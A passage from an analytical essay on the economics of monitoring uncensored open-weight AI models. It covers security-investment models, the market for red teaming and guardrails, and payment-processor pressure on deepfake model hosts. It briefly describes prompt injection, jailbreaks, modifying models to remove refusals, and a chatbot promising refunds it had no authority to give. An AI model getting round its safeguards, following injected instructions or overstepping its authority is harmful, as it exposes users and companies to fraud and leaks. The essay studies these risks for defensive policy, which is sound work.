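The potential victims have the most to gain from monitoring, and as a group they could easily afford it. Suppose the $10 million of harm falls on 500 people, who lose $20,000 each, and that any of 50 million people could have been among them. Each of the 50 million then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a victim, an expected loss of 20 cents a year. The $3 million service would cost each person 6 cents. But finding 50 million people and collecting 6 cents from each would cost far more than the service.

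Nobody knows in advance which 500 people will lose their savings. Those people would have paid for protection if they had known, but before the fraud their risk looks as small as everyone else's. Afterward, it is too late to protect them, and a victim may never find out that an AI model wrote the letter.

Anderson compares this kind of problem to a village where a hundred peasants graze their sheep on common land. A peasant who adds a sheep gets nearly all the benefit, while the other 99 each lose a little grass. None of them loses enough to bother objecting, so everyone adds sheep until the land is ruined. Someone who uploads an uncensored model may similarly gain attention, donations or customers, while the expected harm is spread over millions of people who each have little reason to complain.

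Potential victims would also struggle to judge what they were paying for. Anderson and Moore point out that people who can't tell good security products from bad ones might as well buy cheaper ones. Monitoring is even harder to judge, because when it works, a fraud doesn't happen. A potential victim who receives no fraudulent letters can't tell whether the service worked or nobody was going to send one.

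A bank, an insurer or a government could pay on behalf of many potential victims, which would avoid collecting a tiny sum from each person. But a bank's own losses give it a reason to prevent only the harm it would otherwise have to pay for.

### How much a company should spend on its own security

The s × H rule gives the most a company would pay for a check it can only buy or decline. Often, though, a company can choose how much security to buy, and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) calculates how much a company should spend in that case.

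Their model starts with v, the probability that an attack will succeed if the company spends nothing more on security. The potential loss, L, is the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage a successful one would do to the company. Without further spending, the expected loss is therefore v × L. If the company spends z, the probability that an attack succeeds falls from v to S(z, v). The company's net benefit is:

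net benefit = [v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected loss. Gordon and Loeb assume that more spending always lowers the risk, but by a smaller amount each time and never to zero.

Take the company from the earlier example, with an expected loss of $200,000. One of the formulas that Gordon and Loeb consider divides the probability of a successful attack by a number that grows with spending. Suppose that for this company the number is 1 + z/$50,000. The totals are then:

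| Security spending | Expected loss that remains | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| $25,000 | $133,333 | $158,333 |
| $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| $100,000 | $66,667 | $166,667 |

The company does best by spending $50,000, a quarter of its expected loss. The next $50,000 would prevent only $33,333 of losses. Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad classes of formula, including this one, the best amount to spend never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss (about $74,000 here) and is usually much less.

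The scanner in the earlier example was worth $160,000, which is above the 37% limit. That is the most the company would pay if its only choices were that scanner or nothing. The limit applies when the company can buy any amount of protection and stops when more is no longer worth the money.

The 37% figure does not hold in general, because other formulas can justify spending a larger share of the expected loss, up to 100% if one of the model's conditions is relaxed. The model also covers a single decision about a single threat and assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average outcomes. Gordon and Loeb consider that assumption unrealistic for catastrophic losses and exclude such losses, along with the protection of national or public assets. Their model is therefore a poor guide to how much anyone should spend to prevent a rare disaster caused by a modified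 AI model.

Gordon and Loeb count only the company's own losses, so a company's optimal spending falls when others bear part of the harm. If the company in the table bore only half of the $200,000, its optimal spending would fall from $50,000 to about $21,000. If it bore a quarter or less, it would spend nothing, because the first dollar of security prevents about $4 of harm and the company would get back at most $1 of that. A company that bears none of the loss should spend nothing under any formula, because security would save it no money.

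A company may also spend nothing on a problem that could cost it a lot. Gordon and Loeb show that, under some assumptions, extremely vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that a company is better off leaving it unprotected and protecting something else. So a company that doesn't buy a behavioral test may still have something to lose from bad behavior, but the test may prevent too little of the loss to justify its price.

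### When one company supplies the model and another uses it

Gordon and Loeb consider a company acting alone, but companies often get their AI models from someone else. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how a model's supplier and its buyers divide the work of making it safe. Nikita Tsoy, a researcher at Sofia University's INSAIT institute, gives the example of several travel agencies whose chatbots all run on the same company's model. If a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers.

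In Tsoy's model, each agency pays for accidents involving its own chatbot. The provider doesn't pay for them and earns money only from the fees that agencies pay to use the model:

provider's profit = access fees − cost of running the model − safety spending

The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, for example by collecting more training data.
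2. Each agency negotiates its fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for itself.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

The agencies invest in safety because they bear the cost of accidents. Competition generally makes them invest more than would maximize the companies' combined profits, since an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals.

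The provider also has a reason to invest, because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it keeps only part of the gain, and its share depends on its bargaining power. As that power shrinks, its added investment falls to zero. The agencies might together be willing to pay the provider for more safety work, but they don't because each negotiates only its own fee. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem.

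The next table applies his formulas to an invented case with 20 agencies that pay flat subscription fees. Safety data costs the same whoever collects it, but the provider's data is less suited to travel bookings. Its usefulness grows with the square root of its quantity, so 100 units of it are only as useful as 10 units of an agency's own data. Each agency wants the equivalent of 12 units of its own data. The model starts with one unit, which represents its safety before any additional training.

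| | Provider keeps half the gain | Provider invests to maximize combined profits | Provider adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's data, including the starting unit | 25 | 100 | 1 |
| Data each agency adds | 7 | 2 | 11 |
| Safety level of each chatbot | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Total data | 165 | 140 | 221 |

The chatbots are equally safe in all three cases, because the agencies make up for whatever the provider leaves undone. The provider's underinvestment only wastes money on duplicated work. In other cases, the provider would have done more than the agencies would do alone, so a cut in its spending does make the chatbots less safe. The agencies fill the gap only because they bear the losses from accidents, and they would have no such reason to act if the harm fell entirely on outsiders.

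Tsoy's model has no user who downloads an AI model to commit fraud, which is the main limit on what we can learn from it about uncensored models. Harm to other people affects what the companies spend only if it costs the companies something, such as a fine or lost business. An appendix includes harm to consumers when calculating how much investment would be best for society, but the companies' own choices stay the same. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can gradually reduce.

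Tsoy's main model also leaves out open-weight models, but an appendix considers them briefly. An agency that uses an open-weight model has to do all the additional safety work itself, because no provider's investment benefits every agency at once. Tsoy concludes that safety is "generally lower" as a result. The last column of the table shows the milder version of this problem, in which safety stays the same but each agency has to collect 11 units of data.

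A developer that gives its weights away receives no access fees. In the equation for the provider's profit, its safety spending then brings in no revenue, so it would spend nothing on safety. Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves some of the existing liability from the agencies to the provider, investment doesn't change, because the provider passes the cost on through higher fees. Liability might affect a developer that charges nothing differently, because it has no fee to raise.

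Tsoy's results come from equations, not data on what companies spend, and developers of open-weight models clearly do spend something on safety. The five unmodified models in Sokhansanj's tests refused most unsafe requests, which took training that somebody paid for. Developers may want to protect their reputations or sell other services, motives that Tsoy's equations don't include. But a developer's reputation depends mostly on its own releases, so it has less reason to pay for testing the thousands of versions that other people make from them.

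## Whether cost, difficulty or disagreement explains the gap better

Companies may neglect behavioral monitoring because it costs more than file scanning and gives a less useful answer. A behavioral test takes more work, and its result is harder to turn into a label like the one a file scan gives, because there is no agreed score at which a model counts as dangerous.

Specialists who test the most advanced AI models have the same difficulty. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside testers rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days. What they find depends on their skill, and the model could do worse than anything they see. Organizations also disagree on what counts as a dangerous capability, and often don't state what a model would have to do to fail. Anyone tracking modified models would have these problems with thousands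 of models at once.

Companies pay for behavioral tests of the AI systems they run themselves, so cost and vague results cannot fully explain why they don't pay to track dangerous behavior in modified models.

### The market for red teaming and live filters

A company about to launch a chatbot can pay for red teaming to see where the chatbot fails. After the launch, it can pay for a live filter, often called a guardrail, which reads messages to and from the chatbot and blocks the harmful ones. Vendors often sell the two together. F5 (2025), which sells software for running and protecting applications, has a red-teaming product that simulates thousands of attacks and lets customers turn the findings into filter rules.

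Larger companies have been buying the specialist companies in this field. The details below come from Help Net Security's *F5 moves to secure generative AI with CalypsoAI acquisition* and from the buyers' announcements, including Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024) and Check Point's annual results (2026).

| Specialist | Buyer | Status | Price | Risks named in the announcements |
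|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | Completed September 2024 | Not given | Prompt injection, poisoned data, jailbreaks, unintended results |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Completed September 2025 | $180 million | Data leaks, unsafe outputs, compliance failures |
| Lakera | Check Point | Completed in the last quarter of 2025 | About $190 million in net cash | Prompt injection, data leaks, manipulation of the model |
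| Promptfoo | OpenAI | Announced March 2026 | Not disclosed | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks, misuse of tools, agents that break company policy |

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the AI system reads, such as an email, so that the system follows them instead of its owner's. A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's refusals. Either could make a company's AI assistant hand over confidential files. Buyers also worry that a model will promise a user something it has no authority to deliver, according to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*. If the promise is a refund, the company may have to pay it.

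All of these failures can harm the company that runs the system, and some also harm its customers, whose data may leak. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026) describes the purchase as part of an effort to reduce corporate customers' risks from deploying AI.

The purchases are better evidence that a market exists than that it is large. CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* lists three similar deals, for Aim, Prompt Security and Apex, though Check Point later reported a much lower price for Lakera than CTech had estimated. Only 13 of the 426 security deals SecurityWeek tracked in 2025 involved AI companies, up from eight the year before. F5 expected its purchase of CalypsoAI to have no material effect on its revenue.

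Customer figures are also hard to interpret. OpenAI (2026) says more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies trust Promptfoo's tools, but one of them is free, so some of these companies may pay nothing. By January 2026, F5 had put its red teaming and filters on general sale and said leading Fortune 500 companies already used them, according to Help Net Security's *F5 targets AI runtime risk with new guardrails and adversarial testing tools*. Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS also includes red teaming.

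Customers buy these products even though they make mistakes. Check Point (2025) claims that Lakera's filter detects more than 98% of attacks and wrongly flags less than 0.5% of harmless messages. Suppose a company's chatbot handles a million messages, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that only just met both claims would catch 98 attacks and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so about 2% of its warnings would be correct. The detection and false-alarm rates are the vendor's own figures, and results in ordinary use could be worse.

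So high cost and uncertain results don't stop companies from paying for behavioral checks. This doesn't prove that who bears the loss explains the gap, because a company testing its own chatbot has other advantages over someone monitoring modified models. It tests one system instead of thousands, and it can fix the problems it finds.

Cost helps explain what kind of monitoring exists. Volunteers and academics, who bear almost none of the losses, have counted uncensored models and sent them a few dozen or a few hundred requests. They rarely pay chemists or security specialists to check whether the answers would work. The victims are the same whichever test is used, so who suffers the harm can't explain why the cheap tests are more common.

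### What AI developers pay outside testers for

AI developers also pay for behavioral tests, usually before they release a model. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors payment, either in money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results, but OpenAI reviews and approves what assessors publish about the work.

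Irregular, a security company, tests models for cyberattack skills before release and works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is "generating millions in revenue", according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*. Sequoia invests in Irregular, so it has a reason to present the business favorably, and it doesn't say how much of the revenue comes from AI developers. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, relies mainly on donors and accepts no funding from AI companies, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

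Many of these tests check whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks, whose victims would mostly be outsiders. This weakens the idea that buyers pay only to prevent their own losses. Developers may still be protecting themselves, since Brundage and colleagues say that competitive, reputational and legal pressures push most leading developers to do some safety testing. But if almost any harm to reputation counts as a loss, the explanation would fit any purchase.

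The pressure also varies between developers. According to Brundage and colleagues, Meta, Mistral and xAI, which have all released open-weight models, have worked with outside testers less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic. As of December 2025, they knew of no Chinese models that outsiders had tested before release. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are the two largest families among uncensored models, so the developers whose models people modify most have weaker records of outside testing than OpenAI and Anthropic.

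Even developers that pay for testing usually pay only for tests of their own models. One reason is that the tests help them decide whether and how to release a model, and at that point nobody else has modified it. Another is that outside tests support a developer's claims about its own product. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes them as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards, and a developer makes no such claims about versions modified by others. A developer can also respond to a bad result by delaying its own release or strengthening the safeguards, but it can't do either for a modified version that someone else has published.

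OpenAI made a partial exception for gpt-oss, its open-weight models. Before releasing them, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see whether a malicious actor could bring gpt-oss to the level OpenAI classes as "High" risk in areas such as biology or cyberattacks. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the method and results, and OpenAI changed its training process in response. The assessors did not repeat the training themselves, because OpenAI thought it would take computing infrastructure and expertise that few organizations outside the major AI companies have. Here the cost of the test limited what outsiders did, even though a company was willing to pay them.

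A test like this could make some later monitoring unnecessary. If OpenAI can't make its own model dangerous with a large budget, a hobbyist probably can't either. But the test covered severe biological and cyber risks, and a model far below that level could still write convincing fake letters from a bank. People may also find better ways to modify models after release.

### What a late warning can still prevent

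A company can repair its chatbot or switch it off when red teaming finds a flaw. But when a monitor finds a dangerous derivative, a hub can at most remove the page, which leaves existing copies in use. A warning may therefore do little good, even if someone pays for the monitoring.

In the earlier example, a bank that bore 35% of the harm could justify paying the full $3 million for monitoring, assuming that getting models removed works. If surviving copies reduced the harm prevented from $10 million to $2 million, the service would be worth only $700,000 to the bank. Even a government that cared about every victim equally would have no reason to buy it, because it would cost more than the total harm it prevented.

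The lack of a remedy can explain why a party that stands to lose a lot from dangerous modified models still wouldn't pay to track them: it couldn't act on what it learned. Who the victims are can't explain this on its own. The lack of a remedy also fits the success of red teaming, where the buyer controls the system it tests and can fix the problems it finds.

It is unclear how limited a warning's effect would be. An early warning could prevent most of the downloads a model would otherwise get, and people without a copy would have to look harder for one. Monitoring could also help a developer learn which of its models people find easiest to modify, in time for the next release.

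The money might achieve more if developers spent it before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that removing harmful topics from a model's training data prevents misuse more robustly, though it describes technical protections for open-weight models as immature overall. Removing topics could work for dangerous biology, which a model can't explain well if it never learned it. It is less promising against fraud, because writing a letter from a fake bank takes the same skills as writing one from a real bank.

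### Legitimate uses and disagreement about danger

People who test AI systems for safety need models that don't refuse. OpenAI makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which answer any request, and has given outside experts access to them. For example, it invited specialists to test their own biological scenarios on one, so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. A researcher without this access might use an uncensored model from a hub.

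Other people have similar reasons. A security researcher may need attack code to test a company's defenses, and a novelist may want convincing letters for a fictional swindler. A team that moderates an online forum may need thousands of invented abusive messages to train its filter. All of them could use the same file as the fraudster. A behavioral test would give that file the same score whoever used it, because the test measures only the model.

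People also disagree about which answers are harmful. Sokhansanj counted a poem about Taiwan's sovereignty as unsafe, but many people would want a model to write it. A hub that labeled a model dangerous for writing such a poem would be taking a side.

A company testing its own chatbot can avoid most of this argument by writing its own rules. If its policy forbids the chatbot from discussing politics, the poem counts as a failure, and nobody outside the company has to agree. But a public monitor has no set of rules that everyone accepts.

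A hub may hesitate to label models by behavior even if someone else paid for the tests, partly because it would still have to decide what the results meant and answer to uploaders who disagreed.

But companies pay for file scanning despite a similar disagreement. Protect AI and JFrog disagree about harmless-looking code, and both found customers. A monitor could also avoid many disputes by reporting only a few kinds of behavior that almost everyone would want to prevent, such as helping to defraud pensioners. Disagreement is therefore a stronger argument against a general "dangerous" label than against monitoring for specific crimes.

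### Risks to testers and hosts

Researchers who test a closed AI service may have to break its terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbors, which are rules that would protect researchers who act in good faith and follow established best practices. This problem is smaller for open-weight derivatives, because the tester can run the model on a private computer without anyone's permission.

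Some tests are legally risky because of what the model would produce. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, modified open-weight image generators are now the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Creating such images is a crime in many countries, so a tester there can't send a model a list of requests and grade the results. Testing therefore carries the greatest legal risk for a kind of model that criminals are known to use.

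A hub that tested its own models would face different risks. It would know which ones help with crimes, and leaving them online could look worse than not having checked. Removing them could anger researchers and hobbyists with legitimate uses. Even publishing a total might lead to headlines about how many dangerous models the hub hosts. Brundage and colleagues warn that media backlash over reported safety incidents can give developers a reason to obscure information, and a hub could have the same reason.

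These risks could stop a tester or hub that already had the money, so they explain inaction that a lack of funding doesn't. They probably don't explain the whole difference, because Hugging Face publishes malware warnings even though these also draw attention to dangerous files on its site. It may accept that embarrassment because the warnings help people who download its models.

### How much harm uncensored models add

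Monitoring would also be a poor use of money if criminals could do nearly as much harm without uncensored models. What matters is the difference between what they do with these models and what they would do otherwise, which researchers call marginal risk:

added harm = harm done with the model − harm done with the next best tool

Suppose a fraudster sends 1,000 letters written by an uncensored model and ten people lose their savings. If letters he wrote himself would have deceived eight of the ten, the model added two victims. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that an open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only replicates abilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

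This could change whether the lack of monitoring is a problem. In the earlier example, suppose the $10 million was the harm criminals did with the models that the service got removed. If criminals could have done 80% of that harm with other tools, removing the models would have prevented only $2 million of it, less than the service's $3 million price. The service would be worth its price only if at least 30% of the harm required the models.

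Instead of using an uncensored model, a fraudster could ask an ordinary one to write a polite letter that asks customers to confirm their account details, which looks like a routine business request. Sokhansanj found that unmodified models also comply with some plainly unsafe requests. The fraudster could also switch to a different uncensored model. There are several thousand, so removing one would make almost no difference to him, even if all of them together add a lot of harm. A monitor's value therefore depends on getting most of the suitable models removed, including their copies.

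Open-weight models are fairly close in capability to the best closed models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts them 6 to 12 months behind. Under the risk management framework, only open-weight releases that surpass the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and monitoring, so most derivatives would be a low priority. But for someone with a harmful request, a closed model that refuses it, on a service that can close their account, is a poor substitute for a slightly weaker model that complies in private. Comparing only capabilities can therefore understate the added harm.

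The answer can also change over time. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose better reasoning makes misuse more practical if people get past its safeguards, which further training can weaken. It recommends deciding in advance which conditions should lead to a model being tested again.

Direct evidence of harm is clearest for image generators, because they have become the usual tool for the serious crime of making abuse material. This shows that criminals choose modified models, but not how much abuse material people would make without them.

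The evidence for text models is much weaker. Sokhansanj and others measured whether uncensored models comply with harmful requests, and most reports of people using these models are anecdotal. Neither kind of evidence shows how many crimes would not have happened without the models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. According to the framework, most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

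OpenAI had specialists try biological scenarios on one of its own helpful-only models and score how much it could help someone with their expertise compared with a novice. The scores are judgments about what might happen, and they concern OpenAI's own model, so they provide little evidence about fraud with a modified open-weight model. A more direct experiment could show volunteers letters written with an uncensored model, with an ordinary model and by hand, and count how many people each kind deceived.

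Doubts about added harm may explain how public and charitable funders spend their money. These funders often pay to prevent harm to other people, so they shouldn't be put off because the victims are outsiders. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The computing for a full comparison of every known uncensored original would cost less than 1% of that budget. But the best-known work of the institute and METR is on the most advanced models. According to Brundage and colleagues, testers with limited time choose systems partly by how much risk they expect and how much they would learn. A tester who expects the most capable models to cause the worst harm has a reason to leave most derivatives for later, regardless of who the victims would be.

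## Cases where someone was made to pay for harm to others

If companies pay mainly to prevent their own losses, making a company bear other people's losses should change what it does. This seems to have happened with cash machine fraud. According to Anderson, when an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless, and fraud became widespread. American banks had much less fraud even though they spent less on security, because they spent the money more effectively. Spending alone can therefore be a poor measure of whether making a company bear a loss has worked.

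### Infected home computers

Varian pointed out that universities bore little of the cost of attacks launched from their computers. He proposed charging the operators of the networks that the attack traffic came from. Anderson explains that the operators could then press their customers to install protective software, or include it in the subscription.

Governments mostly tried milder measures. Japan in 2006 and Germany in 2010 started national programs in which internet providers told customers that their computers were infected and directed them to help. Both governments helped fund the programs, and the providers contributed staff time. The programs didn't really test Varian's proposal, because nobody charged the providers for the damage that infected computers did to others.

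Hadi Asghari, Michael Ciere and Michel van Eeten of Delft University of Technology measured what such programs achieved in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015). They tracked Conficker, a worm that had infected millions of Windows computers, by counting the machines that still tried to contact its servers, which defenders had taken over. After six years, nearly a million machines were still infected. The national programs had no visible effect on how fast a country cleaned up. A country's level of technological development and its use of unlicensed software explained much more of the difference between countries. Conficker was a hard case, though, because its makers had abandoned it and some providers may have decided that a dormant infection wasn't worth the support calls.

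An internet provider can clear more infections if it is willing to inconvenience its customers. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Orçun Çetin and colleagues studied 220 customers of one provider whose devices were infected with Mirai, malware that attacks internet-connected equipment such as cameras. When the provider quarantined customers, cutting off their normal internet access until they dealt with the problem, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days. Emailing customers made no observable difference. However, 58% to 74% of infections also disappeared among people who received no notice, so the quarantine probably added between 18 and 34 percentage points.

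The provider could do this because researchers and nonprofits were already compiling lists of infected addresses. A hub that wanted to cut off the makers of dangerous models would need a similar list, but there is little funding to compile one.

### Image models of real people

Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models, is a closer comparison because the people harmed are outsiders and the site hosts the models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a University of Oxford study, found 34,439 models on Civitai that their makers had tagged "Celebrity" and that people had downloaded 14.9 million times. Most were small add-on adapters. Someone could make one from as few as 20 photographs of a person in about 15 minutes on a good home computer.

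Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women. Some of the "celebrities" were not well known, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers relied on names, tags and descriptions and did not generate any images, so their figures don't show how many people used the models to make sexual images, though many descriptions hinted at this use.

Civitai had some financial interest in this activity because it sold Buzz, an on-site currency (about 1,000 to the dollar) that users could spend on generating images or offer as a reward for custom work. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these paid requests, posted between October 2023 and January 2025, and confirmed that 323, about 7%, asked for the likeness of a real person. According to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake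 porn; authorities stepping in*, 86% of the deepfake requests involved adapters, which a buyer can use to make any number of images.

Civitai already banned sexual images of real people, but the ban did not clearly cover models. Hawkins and colleagues explain that a model could stay as long as the sample pictures on its page were decent. Hugging Face's rules went further and forbade content published without the consent of the people it represents, but the researchers still found almost 200 such models there.

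Payment companies then forced Civitai to change its rules. In April 2025 the site added several categories of content to its moderation system to satisfy them, according to its own account, *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025). 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai also stopped creators from earning money on the likenesses of real people and made that content harder to find. The site still lost its card processor and would have to stop taking card payments on 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

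The day before that deadline, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of every model and image of a real person. The company said it had to do this to continue talks with specialist payment partners, and that it had to finish within the week.

Civitai also blamed new laws, including the US Take It Down Act, which the president had signed that week. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones (Dupree, Hanlon and Laub, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Is Now in Full Effect*, 2026). Websites had a year, until 19 May 2026, to comply with its takedown rules (Skadden, *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images*, 2025), but Civitai had only days to meet its payment partners' demand. The law may have influenced the payment companies too, so we can't fully separate the two causes,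 but the threat to Civitai's income better explains the hurry.

Payment companies can face lawsuits over what a website hosts. McGrady (2026), in *Court*, reports that a US federal judge ruled in July 2026 that Visa must face claims that it profited from child sexual abuse material on Pornhub and related sites. The ruling came after Civitai's ban and doesn't establish that Visa did anything wrong, but it shows how harm to people who aren't Visa's customers could become expensive for Visa.

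Civitai later built a much larger moderation system. By November 2025 it was scanning prompts, model descriptions and images, looking for the faces of known people, and collecting millions of user ratings a month. It had also launched a service that accepted card payments through Stripe, and it credited its moderation for making this possible. In *From Regex to Real-Time*, the company calls moderation a "competitive advantage, not just a cost center".

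This is what we would expect if companies pay to prevent their own losses. The women depicted in these models had been harmed for years, but Civitai banned the models when it risked losing card payments. The checks it paid for were fairly simple. A name or sample picture usually shows whom a model depicts, so Civitai could enforce much of its ban without running each model. Names and pictures would not show how much a text model could help a fraudster.

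### Where the banned models went

Civitai briefly let uploaders keep access to their banned models, and users organized to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. That is about one for every seven "Celebrity" models in the Oxford count, although the two figures don't cover exactly the same models. Many other users moved to a rival site, Tensor.Art. By July 2025, it had also announced restrictions under pressure from payment companies.

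Some of the banned models ended up in places where this pressure has had less effect. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tracked a 4chan board where people requested and shared AI-generated sexual images of real people. Over 41 days in early 2026, it found links to 1,451 models described as suitable for sexual images, 98.7% of which came through a single public archive of models that other sites had removed. Nearly all the models in this archive had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, and 63% of them, or roughly 900, had been deleted from the original site at least once.

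The study shows that a determined community can keep hundreds of deleted models available, much as uncensored text models survived in other people's copies in 10a Labs' study. Its figures don't show that most deleted models survive, because the researchers counted only links that still worked, and people on the board would naturally share links to an archive that keeps its files.

The ban also doesn't stop newer tools that can make sexual images and videos from a single photograph, without a model trained on the person. Deleting every model of a named person would therefore do little for a student whose classmate has one picture of her. Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the sexual images and videos on the board depicted people who weren't celebrities.

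Closing a whole site may also move the activity elsewhere. MrDeepfakes, a large website for fake pornography of real people, shut down in May 2025 after what it called a critical service provider stopped serving it. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) estimated how many deepfake posts three other forums would have had without these events, based on the number of posts in other categories of pornography on each forum. The actual numbers were at or above the estimates on all three, and the increases lasted.

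The researchers conclude that the activity moved instead of shrinking, but they did not measure how much disappeared with MrDeepfakes, so the total could have fallen even as the three forums grew. The rise on one forum began before the House vote, so something else, such as better image generators, may have contributed. The researchers also found no evidence that the forums were removing deepfakes, so the study provides little evidence of what the law could achieve with active enforcement.

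### Child sexual abuse material

Hosts have stronger legal duties for child sexual abuse material. American law requires online services to report it once they know about it, but not to search for it. Britain's Online Safety Act goes further, requiring services to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report that Ofcom, the British regulator, has formally demanded information from 4chan and one of the other two forums in the deepfake study.

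Hosts buy a lot of detection software. Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, sells a tool called Safer that checks uploaded files against a database of known abuse material and uses machine learning to look for new material. According to Thorn's *Safer Impact Report 2026* (2026), customers processed 415.4 billion files in 2025. This is the vendor's own figure, and it measures how much customers scanned, not how much abuse they found or what they paid.

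The abused children are not Thorn's customers, and they usually don't use the sites that buy Safer. So companies will sometimes pay to detect harm to outsiders. Their legal duties probably matter, but so does the disgrace of hosting this material, and some would no doubt pay simply to protect children. Detection is also unusually easy to automate. The file itself is illegal, nearly everyone agrees that it should be removed, and a site can recognize a known image without judging how someone might use it. This market therefore fits the idea that companies pay for easy checks and the idea that they pay to prevent their own losses about equally well.

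Some of this work extends to modified models. Hawkins and colleagues report that Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for making child sexual abuse material, and was removing another five to ten models a month. They found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic images of minors. This suggests that a hub can keep out a particular kind of modified model if it tries, at least when the maker's purpose is obvious.

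In November 2025 the UK government proposed changing the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 so that ministers could authorize AI developers and child-protection organizations to test less obvious models without breaking the law. The proposal would not require anyone to run or fund the tests, so a charity with permission would still have to find the money. It also would not help with text models used for fraud, which people can already test legally.

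Fanvue, a website where creators sell content to subscribers, mentions the same Act in its *Non-consensual Intimate Image Takedown Policy* (2026). The policy explains how people can ask Fanvue to remove intimate images, and it applies only to content on its own site. A host can follow such a procedure without knowing which model made an image.

### Lawful content and small sites

Pressure strong enough to change what a site does can also lead it to remove harmless content. Civitai's ban covered innocent pictures as well as sexual ones. For example, it covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face.

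Payment companies have also pushed sites to remove fiction. *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction* (V, 2026) reports that pixivFANBOX cited concerns raised by payment processors, and that even posts several years old were affected. FAKKU, which publishes adult manga in English, lost its account with a longtime payment partner without warning. It blamed new AI compliance systems and a misunderstanding of manga, according to *Adult Manga Publisher FAKKU Addresses Payment Processor Issues, Investigates Additional Payment Options* (Tai, 2026). Another publisher, Manga Planet, closed its digital platform in March 2026, partly because of payment restrictions. These are the publishers' accounts, and the payment companies may disagree.

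A payment company held responsible for one kind of harm to outsiders may cause another by being too strict. Suppose it earns $50,000 a year from a small website and thinks there is a 1% chance each year that the site will cost it $10 million in legal trouble. Its expected loss is $100,000 a year, twice what it earns from the site, so it drops the site. If everything on the site is legal, the artists and readers lose something they valued, and the payment company bears none of that loss.

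Small sites also have less money for checks. Civitai had raised more than $5 million from investors and had about 3 million registered users by late 2024, according to Ghosh and colleagues, but a hub run by volunteers has no such resources. If the law required a volunteer hub to run a full comparison of every new text model, at about 14 GPU-hours each, checking 2,000 uploads a month would cost roughly $70,000 a month in computing alone. Testing the models only on harmful requests would cut that to about $5,000, which may still be more than the volunteers have. A small hub might close or move to a country without the rule, and large hubs would gain users.

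Lawmakers could reduce these costs by limiting the duty to large hubs, or to popular models advertised as not refusing requests. Fraudsters could still use the exempt hubs, but most hobbyists would be unaffected.

### EU rules on modified models

The European Union has the most detailed rules about who is responsible for a modified AI model. Under its AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on these duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

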